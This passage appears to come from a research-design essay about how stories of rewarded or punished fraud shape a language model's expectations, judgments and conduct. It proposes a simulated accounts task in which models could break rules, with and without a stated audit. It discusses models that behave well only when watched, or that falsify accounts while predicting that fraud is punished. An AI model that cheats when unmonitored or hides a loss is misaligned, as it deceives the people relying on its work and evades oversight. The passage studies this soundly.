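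These versions match Bandura's three film endings, except that Bandura's successful attacker received both sweets and praise. A child could have learned either that attacking brings rewards or that adults approve of it. To separate these explanations, nobody in the rewarded version should know what the accountant did, and the narrator should stay neutral. The adviser should be polite and helpful, because a test with gangsters might find no effect simply because assistants don't imitate gangsters.

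Another group of models should read the same stories with the wrongdoing removed. Without this group, researchers could find that stories of punished wrongdoing do less harm than stories of rewarded wrongdoing, but not whether they do any good. The experiments on children's lying included a similar comparison, and children who heard about a punished liar were no more honest than those who heard an unrelated story.

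There is a theoretical reason to expect the endings to have little effect on conduct. A model learns a story from left to right, so what it learns from each one has two parts:

log P(wrong, ending | opening) = log P(wrong | opening) + log P(ending | opening, wrong)

The first part of each story, which is the same for all three endings, trains the model to write the wrongdoing. The second part differs, and trains the model to predict what happens after somebody has done wrong. Both parts train the same network, and the experiments with spreadsheets and with reactions to everyday events show that what a model learns in one place can spread to another. Without any such spread, a model that had read 2,000 stories about dismissed accountants would be just as ready to hide a loss as one that had read 2,000 about rich ones. The experiment would measure how far the effect of a punishment spreads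 back to the act. In a second version, the researchers could train the models only on the endings, with the earlier text as context, so that no model practised writing the wrongdoing.

The tests should keep expectation, judgment and conduct apart:

- For expectation, the models would read new stories that stop just after a wrong, and the researchers would record how probable they consider each kind of ending. They should also ask how often such frauds come to light in real life, since a model might change its predictions about fiction alone.
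- For judgment, the models would rate how wrong various acts are, without hearing how they turned out.
- For conduct, each model would carry out a simulated task, such as managing accounts, in which breaking a rule would help it reach its goal. Half the time the instructions would mention an audit, and half the time they would state that nobody checks the records.

The researchers should use fixed messages in the last test, so that a model that gives in to a persistent user doesn't look like one that has learned to cheat. Different patterns of results would then support different explanations:

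| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The endings change expectations only | The model has learned how these stories end and nothing more |
| The endings also change judgments | The model treats punishment as a sign that an act is wrong |
| Models that read about punishment behave better, but only when an audit is possible | Deterrence |
| They behave better even when nobody checks | A broader change in the character the assistant plays |
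| All three groups behave equally badly, and worse than models that read no wrongs | Imitation of the act, whatever its ending |

If 16% of conversations went wrong after one ending and 10% after another, about 500 conversations per group would normally give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. But conversations with the same model aren't independent, because a quirk from one training run affects all of them. The researchers would need to train several copies on each ending and check that the difference holds across copies.

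They should then repeat the tests with the stories mixed into ordinary text, and again after further training that includes a few examples of the opposite conduct. The charter experiment suggests that the three tests could give different results at this stage. For example, a model might still predict that fraudsters lose their jobs while falsifying the accounts itself.
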